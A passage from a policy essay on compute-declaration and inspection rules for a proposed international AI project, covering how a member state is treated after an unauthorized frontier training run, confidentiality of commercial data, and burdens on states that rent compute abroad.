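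A should keep its benefits if it reported the run promptly and used all its powers to halt it. If it lost them despite doing so, other governments would learn to hide what they found. But a minister might have quietly encouraged the company, so A should gain nothing from the run. It should prosecute those responsible, seize any copies of the model in A and forbid its agencies to use the model. If A's army is using the model a year later, the members should treat the run as A's own breach. The duty to report and halt the run comes from Scher and colleagues, but the rules about A's benefits and the finished model are an inference.

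### Objections to the package

Governments may find these conditions too intrusive, especially for their armed forces. O'Keefe expects states may be less willing to regulate their own AI development than that of private companies. The declaration would also show other governments which foreign clouds A's ministries depend on. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but they admit that treating these sites differently could look unfair. For a secret account abroad, A could declare only the country and the number of chips, but inspectors with security clearance would need to see the contract and enough usage data to rule out a frontier run.

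The declarations would also contain commercial secrets that some members of the project could profit from. In Forethought's design, the project hires companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and companies worth more than $1 trillion can buy shares in it. A Dutch developer would not want either group to see its plans. Scher and colleagues' proposal would make the problem worse by giving the American and Chinese governments all the information its technical body receives, unfiltered.

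The office that adds up providers' reports could also hold the declarations and give members only national totals and evidence of suspected breaches. Its staff could face criminal penalties for leaks, as International Atomic Energy Agency staff do. Inspectors could check prices and customer names at the company's offices without taking copies. Some information would probably leak anyway, but much of it would lose its commercial value once the company released its model.

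The package would also burden countries that rent computing abroad more than those that have it at home. A country that rents all of its 20,000 H100s abroad would need provider consents and host agreements for every one, while a country with 500,000 at home would need none. The second country should have to open its data centers to the same checks, or the package would penalize states for being unable to build data centers of their own.

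The project could also supply such states with computing power so that they don't have to lease it abroad. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a "compute bank" that members could use remotely, and O'Keefe lists dedicated capacity for running models among the possible benefits of membership. At $2 an hour, 20,000 H100s would cost the project $350 million a year if it supplied them free. The country would no longer need a foreign provider's consent or a host agreement for these chips, but it would depend on the project. Forethought's proposal would put all of the project's data centers in founding member states, half of them in the United States. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on those machines would find it hard to risk a dispute with the other members, so the treaty should require the project to keep ordinary services running even during a suspension.
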